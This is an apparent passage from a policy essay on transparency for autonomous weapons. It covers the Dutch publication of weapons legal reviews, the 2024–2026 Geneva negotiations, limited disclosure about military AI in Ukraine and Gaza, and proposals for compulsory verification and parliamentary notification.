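The Netherlands publishes findings from its legal reviews of weapons. J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, who heads the international law department at the Dutch defence ministry, explained how this came about in the *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. He judges the policy favourably, but he is also secretary of the commission that conducts the reviews, so his assessment is not independent.

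The Dutch commission dates from 1978, and for four decades the public could not read its opinions. They were not formally confidential, but the government considered them sensitive because they touched on operations and contained manufacturers' data. It was willing to share the commission's work with other governments, so a foreign ministry could learn more about a Dutch weapon than a Dutch voter could.

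In 2019 the commission advised the minister to review every past opinion for possible publication. After the review ended in 2020, the commission recommended releasing almost all of them, with redactions where necessary, and publishing new ones whenever possible. The government put the opinions on its website, in Dutch. No treaty required this, and the Open Government Act, which makes disclosure the default for Dutch official information, took effect only in May 2022. The ministry wanted accountability, legitimacy and public support for the armed forces. These aims are close to Knuckey's second interest, though Boddens Hosang does not mention her.

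Dutch officials can withhold information to protect national security, relations with other states or a manufacturer's commercial position. Boddens Hosang advises them to check first whether the manufacturer or the armed forces have already released it, since press releases, procurement notices and the trade press reveal a lot. They can also black out a sentence, or put the public performance figures in the opinion and the classified ones in a secret annex. Members of parliament may read some documents in confidence, provided they don't refer to the contents in public debate.

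The Dutch experience is good evidence that governments can publish weapons reviews without obvious harm, but weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. Boddens Hosang gives no example of an opinion on an autonomous weapon. Officials would probably black out the error rates and test conditions in such an opinion, and what remained might confirm little more than that the weapon exists.

The Dutch opinions also deal with weapons and leave out how soldiers used them in particular operations. Boddens Hosang gives this as a reason they are fairly safe to publish. It also means they cover only the "developed" part of Knuckey's phrase "as developed or used". Boddens Hosang does not want publication to become a condition of conducting reviews, because that might discourage states that are still setting up a review process.

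### What the Geneva talks produced

A Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, but the group never came close to requiring states to do what his own government does. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, states should review AWS before deploying them. The draft also encourages "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States", subject to national security and commercial secrecy. "Practices" probably refers to the procedures for reviewing weapons and not to the findings.

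Under other passages, states would have produced information without having to share it outside the government. They were to test the weapons in realistic simulations and have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might violate IHL. They were also to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon selects targets. This would make it harder for an army to avoid a review by calling a new weapon an upgrade, but parliament and other states would not necessarily learn what the second review found.

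The duty to review seems to have become firmer during 2026. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked delegates to delete a phrase that distinguished these measures from states' legal obligations, noting that Article 36 already requires reviews. By the last day of the September session, the paragraph on reviews was among those using "must", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the word on the understanding that each state would follow only the obligations it already had. It also said for the record that nobody should read the report as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". If the sentence on exchanging practices survived, it created no duty to share anything.

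Delegates did more damage by cutting the requirement that AWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The draft they received that summer had included it, as the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) noted with approval. Because these are properties of the weapon, a state could meet the requirement without telling outsiders anything. But if its weapons leave no record of why they struck a target, the state has none to give an investigator later.

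Human Rights Watch found that the final report, which the group finished early on 5 September, no longer mentioned any of the four properties or design and development. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. The following week, in den Bosch presented the report in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed its main elements, from a working description of the weapons to measures on accountability, but did not mention sharing information between governments.

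The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, after a night of concessions, the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". By Løvold's account, they left open what it would contain and whether it would be binding. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

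The dialogue Knuckey proposed therefore still has a forum, but members are not required to discuss disclosure there. The talks were not very open either. Delegates did much of the drafting in a closed meeting. Russia's explanation, that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, became public through informal talk in the corridors.

### Ukraine and Gaza

In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a January 2025 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), the Canadian researcher Branka Marijan examined what governments reveal about military AI. She found that in contemporary conflicts, including those in Ukraine and Gaza, they generally disclose little about which AI-enabled systems armies use, how sophisticated the systems are and how they work.

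Investigative journalists publicised the systems Israel has used in Gaza to generate targets and support commanders' decisions. Israel has argued that it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement. It has released little about how the systems work, and Marijan reports that its assurances did not satisfy people alarmed by the journalists' reports. If Israel is right, the systems are not AWS, because a person decides whether to attack. But human involvement could mean that an officer studies each recommendation or approves it after a glance, and outsiders would need Israel's records to tell which was typical.

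Forces in Ukraine use commercial off-the-shelf technology, which Marijan warns may not have been adequately tested for military purposes. A government that buys a component online and sends it to the front within weeks may itself lack the facts that Knuckey assumed governments have and outsiders don't. Good results in one place may also be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that works well in Ukraine but whose behaviour is harder to predict in a desert.

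Governments have been more willing to promise transparency to their own commanders, which Marijan calls internal transparency. The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 54 states had endorsed when she wrote, calls for systems transparent to and auditable by "their relevant defense personnel". A state can honour this without telling its parliament or its neighbours anything. The declaration's working group on accountability and transparency, led by Canada and Portugal, might eventually produce something outsiders can use.

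Marijan does not expect governments to admit outside auditors soon. She hopes for "translucency" in the uses that most affect global security, where states would exchange their policies and some technical information, alongside binding rules on the weapons. She does not cite Knuckey, but she returns to SIPRI's suggestion from the 2015 session that states describe their standards for deploying weapons and the human control they keep over them.

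Journalists were still supplying much of the information in 2026. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites news reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in their operations in Iran. Claude ran inside a military decision-making platform made by Palantir, and its tasks included assessing intelligence and planning strikes. That does not make it an autonomous weapon. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon by refusing to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, among other uses. This commercial dispute gave the public a hint of what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do.

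### Making disclosure compulsory

Voluntary disclosure has a poor record elsewhere in arms control. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a large secret weapons programme into the early 1990s. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange annual reports on subjects such as their high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but for decades most members sent no report in a typical year.

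A treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid repeating this by making disclosure compulsory and verifiable. Each state would declare the weapons in which it had automated the critical functions, and a state that doubted a declaration could demand an inspection. Inspections could still protect secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers during an inspection, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns by other means.

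Software makes the compromise harder. Inspectors at a chemical plant can take a sample, but inspectors of a drone might need to read its code, which the owner will most want to hide. States would also have to agree to the inspections. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, partly to protect defence and commercial secrets, and Turkey's statement about source code suggests that states would have the same dispute in Geneva.

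*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, by Samarjeet Malik and colleagues, starts from the premise that a government can inform its own legislature without any other state's consent. The paper covers only offensive cyber weapons that act without human approval of each operation. Under its proposal, the government would have to tell a committee with access to classified material what the targets were and what side effects it foresaw, within 72 hours of authorising a deployment. The underlying evidence would stay secret.

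The committee could then hold a closed session to question the staff who had conducted the internal review. Malik and colleagues rely heavily on this step because, they argue, a ministry can easily write an empty notice, but its officials would find it hard to keep a false story consistent through several rounds of questions. The argument is plausible, though they know of no direct test of it in classified oversight.

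Existing law is a serious obstacle. The authors compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most the two American intelligence committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for operations under intelligence authority. Elsewhere, the laws that give a committee access to secrets often restrict its access to particular operations. The British committee may consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing, while Australian law excludes particular operations altogether, whether past, present or proposed. The American military must report within 48 hours any raid to kill or capture a specific person, but it covers its offensive cyber operations in a quarterly briefing.

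Malik and colleagues model their remedy on a Canadian rule. A Canadian minister can stop a parliamentary committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would also require the government to notify the committee as soon as it authorises a deployment. A government could then no longer avoid notifying the committee by declining to make a finding, because the authorisation itself would trigger the duty.

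The scheme would need some changes to cover physical weapons. An army that launches hundreds of loitering munitions a day could hardly send a notice for each, so the duty to notify would probably have to apply to the first use of a new type, or to its introduction in a new theatre. Ministers would still decide what counted as new. They could also postpone the committee's review until the operation ended, which in a war like Ukraine's could take years.
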